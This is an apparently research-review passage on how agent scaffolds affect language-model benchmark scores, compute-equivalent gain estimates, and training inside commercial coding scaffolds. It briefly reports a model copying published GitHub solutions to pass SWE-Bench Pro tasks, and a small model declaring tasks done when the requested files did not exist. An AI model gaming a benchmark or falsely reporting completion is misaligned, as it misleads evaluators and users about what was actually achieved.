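Search can also make an agent worse if it replaces a document that would have fitted in the input. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested this in a simulated bank whose manual had forty sections and 1,746 words. Four open-weight models each handled 156 customer cases under five scaffolds, for a total of 3,120 runs. A program checked the log of each run for forbidden actions and missed required actions. Most of the scaffolds put the whole manual in the model's input, but one required the model to call a search tool, which returned the two sections that shared the most keywords with the query.

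With the model Qwen3.8-flash-next, the search-only scaffold got 82.1% of cases right, the lowest of the five scaffolds. The best scaffold, at 93.6%, had the full manual and a reviewer, a second copy of the same model that had to approve each message and each action that would change an account. A closer comparison to the search-only scaffold is the same agent loop with the manual in its input but no reviewer, which got 89.7% right. After correction for multiple comparisons, this 7.6-point difference was not statistically significant, but the difference between the search-only and reviewer scaffolds was.

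DeepSeek V4 Flash, by contrast, rose from 84.6% with the manual in its input to 89.7% with search, perhaps because the input was shorter. In another scaffold, Huyut added eighty harmless entries of customer history to the input, and the share of cases with a forbidden action or message rose from 9.6% to 11.1% across all models. The test of whether the scaffolds affected the models differently fell just short of significance (p = 0.07), so the contrast between Qwen and DeepSeek is only suggestive.

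Some of the failures came from the search. When it returned no relevant section, agents broke a rule in 17.1% of cases, compared with 10.3% when it returned one. With the full manual in the input, agents made no mistakes with customers in financial difficulty, but with search they got only 84% of those cases right. An agent that has never seen a rule may not know to look for it. A better search tool might fix this, but no scaffold fixed the errors in counting days. Agents were right in only about two thirds of cases on the 14-day right to withdraw from a loan, and the reviewer didn't help, presumably because it made the same mistakes. Huyut recommends using ordinary code for such rules, and each rule takes only a few lines.

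## The first gains from scaffolding, 2023 to 2024, and how they were converted into compute

Researchers first measured large gains from scaffolding in 2023 and 2024. Newer models have since replaced every model in these experiments, and a scaffold that helped GPT-4 a lot may add little to a current model. The results still matter for the debate about restrictions because they showed that new software around an old model could raise its scores as much as switching to a better model might. Researchers also began to express such gains as amounts of training compute, the quantity that most proposed limits would cap.

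### SWE-bench with a single prompt

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, a test made from real bug reports and feature requests. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294 that resolved a reported issue and made at least one failing test pass. A system receives the issue and the project's code from before the fix. It succeeds if its change makes the failing tests pass without breaking others. The average project has 438,000 lines of code, and the average human fix adds or removes 33.

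The models of the time couldn't read a whole project at once, so the team used BM25, the keyword method, to choose files that matched the issue. A single prompt contained the instructions, the issue, the chosen files and an example patch (a text file that specifies which lines to change). The model answered once and couldn't open another file, run a test or correct a mistake. Anthropic's Claude 2 did best, resolving 1.96% of the issues.

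Part of the failure came from this set-up. With room for 27,000 tokens of files, BM25 missed every file that the human programmer had changed in almost half of the tasks. When the team supplied the right files, Claude 2 resolved 4.8% of the tasks, and 5.9% when they also hid most of the code that didn't need changing. Longer inputs lowered Claude 2's score, which fell to 1.22% with 50,000 tokens of files, even though the right files were more likely to be among them. GPT-4 Turbo resolved 1.31%, and only 27% of its patches were in a form that the patching program could apply.

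Still, Claude 2 failed on more than 90% of tasks even when given exactly the right code, so better search alone would not have solved the problem. Jimenez and colleagues described their baselines as the simplest possible and encouraged others to try agents.

### SWE-agent and its ablations

Several of the same researchers took up the suggestion. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) put GPT-4 Turbo in an agent loop with commands designed for a language model. This was a fixed-model comparison, a test in which only the scaffold changes. The team also tried a loop with only an ordinary shell on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 more self-contained tasks.

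| Set-up for GPT-4 Turbo | Full test | Lite | Cost per solved task (Lite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, files chosen by BM25 | 1.31% | 2.67% | $0.13 |
| Loop with an ordinary shell | Not tested | 11.00% | $1.46 |
| SWE-agent | 12.47% | 18.00% | $1.67 |

On the full test, the same model solved more than nine times as many tasks. On Lite, the plain loop accounts for about 8 points of the gain and the special commands for another 7. Some of the plain loop's score came from a worked example in the input. Without that example, it solved only 7.33% of tasks. The team had designed the commands for GPT-4 Turbo, but they also helped Claude 3 Opus, whose score on the full test rose from 3.79% to 10.46%. Guo and colleagues credit SWE-agent with being the first to show experimentally that the design of an agent's interface matters when the model is fixed.

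The team ran ablations, removing or changing one part of the interface at a time to find out which parts mattered.

| Change to SWE-agent | Score on Lite |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| No editing command | 10.3% |
| Editing command without an error check | 15.0% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Whole file shown instead of 100 lines | 12.7% |
| 30 lines shown instead of 100 | 14.3% |
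| Full history instead of the last five results | 15.0% |
| No worked example | 16.3% |

The editing command mattered most. Without it, the model had to rewrite entire files or use text-substitution programs that make a change without showing the result. SWE-agent's command replaces a range of lines and displays the new version. It also runs a linter, a program that checks code for mistakes such as wrong indentation, and rejects edits that introduce serious ones. More than half of the runs on the full test included at least one failed edit. Attempts to edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failure, so catching mistakes early was worthwhile.

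More surprisingly, the agent did worse with a search tool that showed matches one at a time, as many code editors do for people, than with no search commands. It tended to step through every match until it used up its budget or context window. The final version of the tool lists the matches briefly and, if there are more than 50, prompts the agent to narrow its query.

The smaller differences may be noise. One percentage point on Lite is only three tasks, so the roughly two points that the worked example added could easily be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the drops of six to eight points.

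Every component in the table is ordinary software, and linters are decades older than language models. But the team found the design by experiment, as researchers do. They read records of the agent's failures on practice tasks, changed the commands, and systematically tested combinations of settings.

The interface also needed a capable model. The team tried open models such as Llama 3, but they did poorly as agents, in some cases because their context windows were too small. Even with GPT-4 Turbo, 52% of the failures on Lite ended in a fix that was wrong or too narrow, and better editing commands wouldn't have helped much with those. The 52% figure comes from an automatic classification that agreed with the researchers' own labels 87% of the time.

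### Compute-equivalent gain

A gain of 11 points on SWE-bench is hard to compare with a gain of 11 points on a mathematics test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, had proposed a common unit five months before SWE-agent came out. Suppose that developers train a model with compute $C$, and that a technique then raises its score from $p$ to $p^*$. Let $C'$ be the training compute that would have produced a model with score $p^*$ without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is

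$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

The definition assumes that developers use the compute as efficiently as possible in both cases. Suppose a scaffold adds 10 points to a score and each doubling of training compute adds 5. Matching the scaffold would take two doublings, so the gain is 2 × 2 = 4. In general, if a technique adds $g$ points and each doubling adds $d$, the gain is $2^{g/d}$.

Davidson and colleagues relied on published results instead of running their own experiments. They looked for cases in which a smaller model using a technique beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute gives a lower bound on the gain from the technique.

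The compute estimate for scaffolding rests on one case, LATS (Language Agent Tree Search), which makes a model write several candidate solutions, test them, comment on the failures and continue from the most promising attempt. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model, but common estimates put GPT-4's at about ten times GPT-3.5's. By those estimates, the gain from LATS on HumanEval was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute.

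The table gives the main estimates in the three groups. It shows training compute as a share of the compute used in the model's original training, and running compute as a multiple of what an answer used before.

| Group | Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Training cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | LATS | More than 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80× |
| Scaffolding | Tree of Thoughts, a search over partial solutions | Too little data | None | About 100× |
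| Tool use | Toolformer | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Tool use | WebGPT | About 13 on long answers to questions | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Tool use | RETRO's retrieval layers, added to a finished model | 43 on one dataset; almost none on two others | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1× |
| Prompting | Solved examples in the input | More than 26 on one benchmark; about 2 on two others | None | 5× to 50× |
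| Prompting | Step-by-step reasoning | About 9 or more on several benchmarks | None | Up to 10× |

All three tool-use techniques required some training, so their figures, unlike those for scaffolding and prompting, don't show what a developer could achieve if all training were banned. "Scaffolding" is a narrower category here than in most later work, which counts tools and prompts as parts of a scaffold.

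The gain from LATS also required more computation. Lifland, Becker and Campos extended the analysis for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*. The creators of LATS confirmed to them that the method used about 168 times as much computation per problem, roughly double the first estimate. A limit on training compute wouldn't cover any of this extra computation.

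Lifland and colleagues also collected the scores behind the estimate. GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% of HumanEval alone, 56.9% with ReAct, 68.1% with Reflexion, which makes the model review its failed attempts, and 86.9% with LATS. For GPT-4 alone, four papers had reported 67%, 80%, 82% and 87%. GPT-3.5 with LATS clearly beat the first three figures but only matched the fourth, so even this lower bound depends on which GPT-4 measurement one accepts.

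### Problems with the measure

The conversion works only if researchers know how the score rises with training compute. If extra compute barely raises the score on a test, almost any technique appears equivalent to a huge increase in compute. In the invented example, if each doubling of compute added 1 point instead of 5, the same 10-point scaffold would count as a 1,024-fold ($2^{10}$) gain in compute without being any more useful.

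On HotpotQA, a test of questions that require several facts, LATS scored 39 points more than ReAct. GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 with about ten times the compute, so Davidson and colleagues calculated that the gain from LATS was equivalent to about 400 ($10^{39/15}$) times as much compute. They called this estimate very uncertain because the curve rests on two models. A 20-point gap between those models would have given about 90 times. For a combination of fine-tuning and majority voting on a mathematics test, a similar method gave 1.2 million times, and they acknowledged that some estimates in that set looked implausible.

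The estimated gain from step-by-step reasoning depends heavily on the choice of models. The estimate of about 9 came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training for its size. Its extra compute therefore improved its performance less than it should have, which made the technique look better by comparison. With newer models from Anthropic, Davidson and colleagues found gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight datasets. On the eighth, the calculation was meaningless because the larger model did worse than the smaller one.

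A more basic problem is that many agents do things a bare model can't, such as running a test suite. Davidson and colleagues therefore considered it inappropriate to compare an agent with a larger bare model on such tasks, and suggested comparing scaffolds with each other. SWE-agent's result on SWE-bench is probably the clearest early demonstration of what a scaffold can do, but it can't be meaningfully expressed as an equivalent amount of training compute.

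Gains also vary by task, as the two extremes for Toolformer show, and researchers tend to publish the tests on which their technique does well. Larger models often benefit more, so an estimate from GPT-3.5 may not hold for a model with a hundred times the compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* similarly distinguishes training methods that help at every scale from those that depend on large amounts of compute.

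Finally, nobody knew how to combine the gains. Multiplying the best figures for LATS, Toolformer and solved examples gives a combined gain of 10 × 20 × 26 = 5,200. This is hard to believe because the techniques partly fix the same weaknesses. Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns but had too little data to measure them.

Lifland and colleagues dealt with the overlap by guessing a discount for each technique. They estimated the total gain from scaffolding before LATS at 7 and the gain from LATS on an average task at 20. Multiplying these would give 140, but they first raised the smaller number to the power of 0.4, which gave $7^{0.4} \times 20$, or about 44. Their only direct evidence pointed the other way, since LATS and ReAct together gained slightly more on HotpotQA than the product of their separate gains. That calculation relied on the same two-model curve, so it is weak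 evidence.

### Compute limits and later estimates

The measure appeals to people who set compute limits because it has the same unit as the limit. A regulator who believes that models become dangerous at 100 units of training compute, and that scaffolds have a gain of 4, can set the cap at 25. But if the gain could be anything from 1 to 400, depending on the task, the same reasoning supports any cap between 100 and 0.25. The regulator would also be treating a gain on one kind of task as a general improvement, which Davidson and colleagues explicitly warned against.

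Their policy advice didn't depend on an exact number. They recommended testing models for dangerous abilities with the best available enhancements, and taking precautions before a model reached the level considered dangerous, in case someone improved it later. They also noted that monitoring large collections of chips would miss enhancements that need little compute, and concluded that governance should cover enhancements and deployment as well as training. This is a reason to monitor scaffolding, but it doesn't settle whether a drafter should forbid research on it.

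METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, likewise advised a safety margin for later improvements. To estimate how large the margin should be, METR ran preliminary experiments on agents built from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It compared the effect of OpenAI's continued post-training with the effect of its own attempts to get better performance from the models. This kind of test compares the two effects without having to convert them into compute.

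Lifland and colleagues estimated that, measured in equivalent compute, the combined gain from scaffolding, tools, prompting, methods of choosing among answers, and fine-tuning grew about tenfold a year. With other defensible guesses about how much these gains overlap, the rate ranged from about 4 to 40 times a year. They asked readers not to take the number too seriously, wrote that the measure had "serious flaws", and tentatively recommended that future work focus on trends in raw performance.

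The unit is still used to measure other kinds of progress. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* put the gain from training models to reason at length at around 10, with a range of 1 to 100. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated that the training compute needed for a given level of ability was falling by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. MIRI, a research institute that advocates a halt to advanced AI development, included post-training in that figure but didn't isolate the effect of scaffolding.

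Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 scaffolding estimate with current models. Gundlach and colleagues cite the LATS figure but measure price differences at equal accuracy, and METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares scaffolds by the length of tasks agents can complete.

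## How much the choice of scaffold matters for current models

Researchers who compared scaffolds in 2025 and 2026 reached very different conclusions. In one analysis, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in results than the choice of model, and in another it explained 0.3% of the variation. The findings conflict partly because the researchers divided by different totals. Most of the remaining disagreement comes from which models and scaffolds they chose to compare.

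### Comparisons with large differences

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a public collection of agent results that records both accuracy and cost. Its organisers run many models with both a general-purpose scaffold and one built for the particular benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues analysed HAL's data on 18 models and found that, in the most extreme cases, switching from the general scaffold to the specialised one gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so such a switch would cut the price by as much as roughly two years of progress.

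They also tested how well different factors predict an agent's score. The benchmark and the price of the run together accounted for about 52% of the variation in scores. Adding the scaffold to these two factors improved the prediction more than adding the model did. But strong models usually cost more, so including the price already captures some of the model's effect.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) that when models are close in ability and the tasks are long, the scaffold often matters more than the model. In one of their examples, also from HAL, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a 50-task version of SWE-bench with SWE-agent and 34% with HAL's general scaffold. GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%. Both gaps are 17 tasks, which is too large to be luck, but the two scaffolds differ in too many ways to tell which part caused them.

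They therefore ran their own experiment, testing three models with three scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench tasks and running each combination twice. The minimal scaffold neither shortened the context nor retried failed tool calls. The improved one did both, and the full one added self-checks and could return to an earlier state when something went wrong.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
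| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the scaffold changed a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model and keeping the scaffold fixed changed the score by 2.5 to 5 points. Each of the three models came first under one of the scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues count six reversals between pairs of models, but three depend on a lead of half a point, or one success in 200 attempts.

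A larger experiment used GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, gave 139 of the questions to five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with three attempts at each. The scaffolds were a plain ReAct loop, a planner-executor that writes a full plan before it uses any tools, and a planner-actor-rater in which a separate role reviews the progress. The largest gap between scaffolds was on the harder questions, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84% with the planner-actor-rater and 56% with ReAct.

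That 28-point gap leaves out the runs that hit a software error in Anthropic's service. If they count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The ReAct scaffold also had different tools. It had a web browser instead of a search tool, and it lacked a text editor. The other two scaffolds had identical tools and helped Opus by nearly the same amount, so the tools may explain much of the gap. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which probably made a written plan more helpful than it would be in ordinary use.

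Published scores for other models also differ widely between scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened version of SWE-bench, xAI's Grok 4 scored 58.6% with SWE-agent and 72–75% with xAI's own scaffold, according to figures collected by Zhang and colleagues. They caution that different teams built such scaffolds with different budgets, so the scores don't show which part of a scaffold made the difference.

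### Comparisons with small differences

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three open-weight models under three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks, a total of 5,778 runs. One scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, has only a shell and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add special tools for reading, searching and editing files, and don't have that time limit.

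| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of the six differences between scaffolds was statistically significant, and it was just 1.7 points. Inkling did clearly worse with Pi. Overall, the task explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. (Variance measures how widely results spread around their average.)

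The scaffold had a much greater effect on token use, at least for one model. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task with mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million with Pi. GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million with each of the three scaffolds, so Pi doesn't substantially reduce token use for every model.

The pattern was similar in investment banking. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks based on the daily work of junior bankers, such as valuing a company in a spreadsheet, and grades each result on usually more than 100 criteria. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 52.9 and 53.2 under three open-source scaffolds, and GPT-5.2 scored between 54.5 and 56.7. With GPT-5.2, the OpenHands scaffold averaged 30 minutes per task and OpenCode averaged 16, but OpenHands scored slightly lower.

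All three scaffolds could run code, edit files and connect to outside tools, because the benchmark requires it. The experiment therefore compared three complete products and gives little evidence of how much models gain from having a scaffold at all. Lau and colleagues also added bankers' background knowledge and formatting conventions to the prompt, and scores rose significantly. Gundlach and colleagues count written guidance as scaffolding, and by that definition the increase is a scaffold effect.

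### Why the variance shares differ

To separate the model's effect from the scaffold's, researchers often write the score of model $m$ under scaffold $h$ as a sum:

$$y_{mh} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all scores, $\alpha_m$ is the model's average distance from it, and $\beta_h$ is the scaffold's. The interaction term $\gamma_{mh}$ is large when a scaffold suits some models better than others.

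The choice of scaffold can account for little of the variance in scores even when it has a large effect on every model tested. For example, if model A scores 50 with one scaffold and 60 with another, while model B scores 70 and 60, each scaffold averages 60. The scaffold's own share of the variance is then zero, even though changing it moves both models by ten points. Half of the variance comes from the model and half from the interaction between model and scaffold.

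The percentages are also small because Dan and colleagues calculated them as shares of the variance in single pass-or-fail attempts, most of which comes from differences in task difficulty and from chance. The choice of model accounts for only 2.7% of this variance, even though the best and worst models' averages are 8.5 points apart. The choice of scaffold accounts for 0.3%, which corresponds to a gap of 3 points between the best and worst scaffolds.

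Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, averaged over the tasks first, which removes the differences between tasks from the total. They ran five open-weight models under five scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex, on 107 medical tasks with three runs each. The model explained 58% of the variance, the scaffold 12%, the interaction 12% and run-to-run variation the remaining 18%. This looks like forty times the scaffold effect in the programming experiment. But if tasks and repeated runs are left out of both totals, the two results are close:

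| Experiment | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan and colleagues | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Wang and colleagues | 71% | 15% | 15% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3% | 88% | 9% |

The shares in the last row follow from the nine scores in the 100-task experiment. Zhang and colleagues picked three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard, so the choice of model could have little effect on the scores, and built scaffolds that ranged from bare to elaborate. They limit their argument to models of similar strength and don't claim that their ratio holds elsewhere. The comparison is still fair for a company choosing among three nearly equal models.

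In the medical experiment, whether the model or the scaffold mattered more depended on which models were included. In one group of tasks, the agent had to find facts in a patient history too long for its context window. Across all five models, changing the model affected scores on these tasks more than changing the scaffold did. When Wang and colleagues counted only three of the models, with the same tasks and scaffolds, changing the scaffold had the larger effect.

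Even the HAL data don't clearly show that scaffolds matter more than models. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed almost 30,000 runs from the leaderboard without adjusting for price. They put the probability that results vary more between models than between scaffolds at about 50%. The comparison is difficult mainly because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, and adding more tasks would hardly help. On the short version of SWE-bench, the data cover 24 models but only 26 combinations of model and scaffold, so nearly every model ran under just one scaffold.

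Hardy and colleagues found that scaffolds probably change which tasks an agent solves. They estimated an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. Two scaffolds with the same average score may therefore solve different tasks, and a user who can try both could solve more tasks than either score suggests.

The statistical method also adds some uncertainty. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) splits the success of research agents between model and scaffold, but according to its appendix, the split depends on assumptions about which factors interact. The paper therefore tries eight versions of the calculation and keeps the one that best predicts results not used to fit it. A variance share describes only the models and scaffolds in the sample, so a regulator can't use it to determine how far a better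 scaffold could raise a particular model's score.

### Weak baselines and unfinished tasks

The largest gaps between scaffolds often appear when one lets the agent stop before it has finished. Wang and colleagues checked this on two of their four task groups, clinical calculations and patient-history searches. On questions the agent answered under every scaffold, scores differed by only 2 to 6 points across scaffolds in eight of ten comparisons. The share of questions it answered at all differed by up to 54 points. With the ZeroClaw scaffold, one model hit the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 calculation runs.

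They also built a small scaffold in which they could switch off one feature at a time. When they turned off compaction with input limited to about 65,000 tokens, the context of one model, Qwen3.6, overflowed in 67 of 72 runs on browser tasks, and its score fell from 44% to 5%. With the models' normal, larger windows, however, the commercial and open-source scaffolds used compaction in only 2–5% of runs, and a test with short tasks would have shown no benefit from it.

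Very small models depend most on the scaffold. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) presents a scaffold for models that run on a home computer. It prevents the model from declaring the job done if the requested files don't exist. A Gemma model with about two billion parameters scored 0.82 out of 1 with this scaffold and 0.27 with the best of three alternatives. Under those alternatives, 53 of its 54 runs stopped within two minutes, although the model had at least an hour and a half.

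Wang and Huang wrote both the scaffold and the tasks, so this comparison probably overstates the benefit of their design. The effect was smaller on 18 tasks that they hadn't used during development, where turning off five of the six completion checks lowered the score by 0.15 points. Putting the same instructions in the prompt didn't close the gap. The code that checks for a missing file is ordinary software, but for a model this small it can determine whether there is any result to grade.

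A weak baseline can also inflate the measured gains from specialised scaffolds on HAL. Gundlach and colleagues measured most of these gains against one general scaffold, in which the model must write Python for every action, and they note that a baseline without tools would have made the gains look larger still. They also warn that the specialised scaffolds may fit their own benchmarks too closely to work as well elsewhere. A developer who has read hundreds of failed attempts at one kind of task can fix those failures, but the benchmark can't show whether the fixes help with other tasks.

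A scaffold can also appear better because it gives the model access to the answers. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to figures cited by Zhang and colleagues. That gap is about twice the range among six leading models under the standard scaffold. But the tasks come from public projects whose fixes are online. When Dan and colleagues revised the benchmark, they found that one model had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, it could still solve only 237 of those tasks. Nobody has shown that copying explains Claude Code's lead in the older comparison, but the risk is a good reason to trust the newer comparison more, since its agents could connect only to the model.

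### Scaffolds that help one model and hurt another

Most improvements to training methods help nearly every model, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the effects of scaffolds are less predictable. On GAIA, switching from HAL's general scaffold to a specialised research scaffold made some models cheaper and more accurate, while others became less accurate, more expensive or both. On a test of data analysis for science, the specialised scaffold improved every model and made it cheaper to run.

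The best scaffold for a model is sometimes, but not always, the one made by the same company. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) covers 22 combinations of model and scaffold on each of three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of command-line tasks, a Claude model scored 49.2% in Claude Code and 57.1% in OpenHands, and a GPT model scored 55.6% in Codex and 60.3% in Pi. On another benchmark, TUA-Bench, Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude by 3.5 points, but Codex again wasn't the best for GPT.

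The scores on Terminal-Bench 4 are consistent with a set of 63 tasks, which would make the two gaps only five tasks and three tasks. The best score among several alternative scaffolds is also probably inflated by luck. These results show that a company's own scaffold doesn't always score highest, but they don't show that any other scaffold reliably scores higher. *Harness-Bench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, AgencyBench, on which commercial models did best in their makers' own scaffolds.

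In one extreme case from the medical experiment, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B scored 0% on browser tasks in OpenAI's Codex and 26% in Anthropic's Claude Code. It used about 100,000 tokens per run in Codex and 4.1 million in Claude Code, so the Codex runs apparently ended almost immediately. This looks like a compatibility problem that a programmer might fix in an afternoon.

Wang and colleagues traced another mismatch in more detail. Some scaffolds hide their tools behind a search function to save context space. In the team's own scaffold, a model had to find a tool and then call it through a special command. In 95 of 96 runs on clinical calculations, Qwen3.6 found the tools but called them directly by name, and the scaffold rejected those calls. The model usually recovered, so its score didn't change, but it used three times as many tokens. The remedy is to accept the direct call,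 as Claude Code does.

A scaffold can do so much of a task that the choice of model hardly affects the score. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined their own test, in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable service. The standard scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Seven models tied with this scaffold, even after the team corrected a faulty grading method. When the models had to do these steps themselves and the team graded the records against the correct ones, the scores of eight models ranged from zero for two older open models to 0.97 out of 1 for Claude Fable 5.

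For this one task, a few routines of conventional code made weak models as useful as strong ones. This worked because a programmer knew every step in advance. Nobody can write out the steps of an open-ended research project beforehand, so the result doesn't imply that scaffolding could make up for a weak model in general.

### Whether the effect shrinks as models improve

Many people expect scaffolds to matter less as models get better. The mini-SWE-agent team dropped most of its special tools for that reason. The results of the programming experiment also fit this expectation. Scores for Inkling, the weakest model, differed by 7.5 points between scaffolds, while those for each of the two stronger models differed by less than two.

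Some of this shrinkage is a ceiling effect, because a model that already scores near 100% has little room to improve. Suppose a scaffold doubles the odds of success, meaning the ratio of successes to failures. A model that starts at 50% rises to 67%, a gain of 17 points. One that starts at 95% rises to 97.4%, a gain of less than three points, even though the scaffold doubled the odds for both. A fair comparison uses tasks that are hard for strong models too.

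Dan and colleagues picked out 51 such tasks. Depending on the scaffold, Inkling solved 21 to 32 of them, Kimi K3 solved 41 to 45, and GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44. Kimi's gap is about 8 percentage points here, compared with 1.7 on the full set, so the easy tasks had hidden some of the difference. Inkling is still the most sensitive of the three to the choice of scaffold, though much of that comes from its poor results with Pi.

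Starace directly tested whether the gaps between scaffolds are smaller for stronger models, having registered that prediction before collecting any data. The table gives the gap between the best and worst scaffold in percentage points, excluding runs that hit the software error.

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
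| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

The three Claude models fit the prediction on the easier questions, but on the harder ones the strongest Claude model has the largest gap of all. The scaffold barely affects GPT-5.5, also a strong model, at either level. The exact sizes of the gaps are doubtful because the difference in tools affects every comparison with ReAct. Still, the results don't support a general rule that better models need less scaffolding.

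More plausibly, each generation of models makes some aids redundant while people move on to harder tasks that need new ones. A current model doesn't need a special editing command to change a line of code, but it may well need help keeping track of a project that runs for days, a task nobody would have given GPT-4. The total benefit of scaffolding may then grow or shrink, depending on the tasks researchers choose. To measure it properly, they would have to run the same scaffolds with several generations of models on tasks that none of those models has mastered, and none of these experiments does that.

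If training of new models were frozen, existing scaffolds would no longer lose value as new models came out, and developers could spend years fitting their software to the same few models. All of these experiments compare existing scaffolds, so they show how much a user can lose by choosing badly, but not how much developers could gain in those years.

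## How scaffolds feed back into the training of models

A developer can fit a scaffold to a model without changing the model's parameters. A company that trains models can also train a model to work in a particular scaffold. Some companies now do this with the coding agents they sell, so a scaffold built for customers also helps produce the next model.

### One training step

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and a trainer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For an agent, each attempt is a full run of the agent loop.

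The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) from Poolside, a company that builds coding models, describes such training in detail. Suppose the task is to fix the online shop's failing test for Tokyo deliveries. The scaffold runs the model four times, each time on a fresh copy of the shop's code. The attempts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. A checker runs the project's tests on each result. Under Poolside's rules, an attempt earns 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail or time runs out. It earns −0.1 if the agent quits before making a minimum number of tool calls.

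The trainer compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with $b_i$, the average reward of the other attempts:

$$A_i = r_i - b_i$$

The difference $A_i$ is the attempt's advantage. Poolside gives longer attempts more weight in the average, but in this example all four have the same length.

| Attempt | Outcome | Reward | Average of the others | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests pass | 1 | −0.03 | +1.03 |
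| 2 | Tests fail | 0 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 3 | Time runs out | 0 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 4 | Agent quits early | −0.1 | 0.33 | −0.43 |

Leaving out some corrections, the trainer then changes the parameters $\theta$ in this direction:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_i A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(\tau_i)$ is the probability that the model writes the text it wrote in attempt $i$. The change makes the text of attempt 1 more likely and the text of the other three less likely.

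Only the model's own text enters this calculation, but the scaffold affects which attempts succeed. If a better editing tool had made attempt 2 succeed, the trainer would have reinforced that attempt too. If all four attempts had failed, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the task.

### Training inside Cursor, Claude Code and OpenHands

Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in agent, trained its Composer 2 model in the same scaffold that customers use, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). To do this, Cursor ran a separate copy of its product's server software, and the model's training attempts ran on the computing platform that also hosts Cursor's cloud agents. The training version of the scaffold differed in a few ways. For example, it sometimes checked tool-call arguments more strictly to teach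 the model to be precise.

Cursor built Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. On the company's own benchmark, based on its engineers' real coding sessions, Kimi scored 36.0% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. On Terminal-Bench, the score rose from 47.3% to 61.7%. Cursor trained the model on a large collection of code before applying RL, so RL doesn't account for all of the improvement. Some of it may also come from the model adapting to Cursor's scaffold. On a multilingual version of SWE-bench, Kimi scored 65.1% in that scaffold but 73.0% in its maker's own tests, almost as high as Composer 2's 73.7%. Cursor later used the same method for Composer 2.5, which *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists as third on an index of coding agents.

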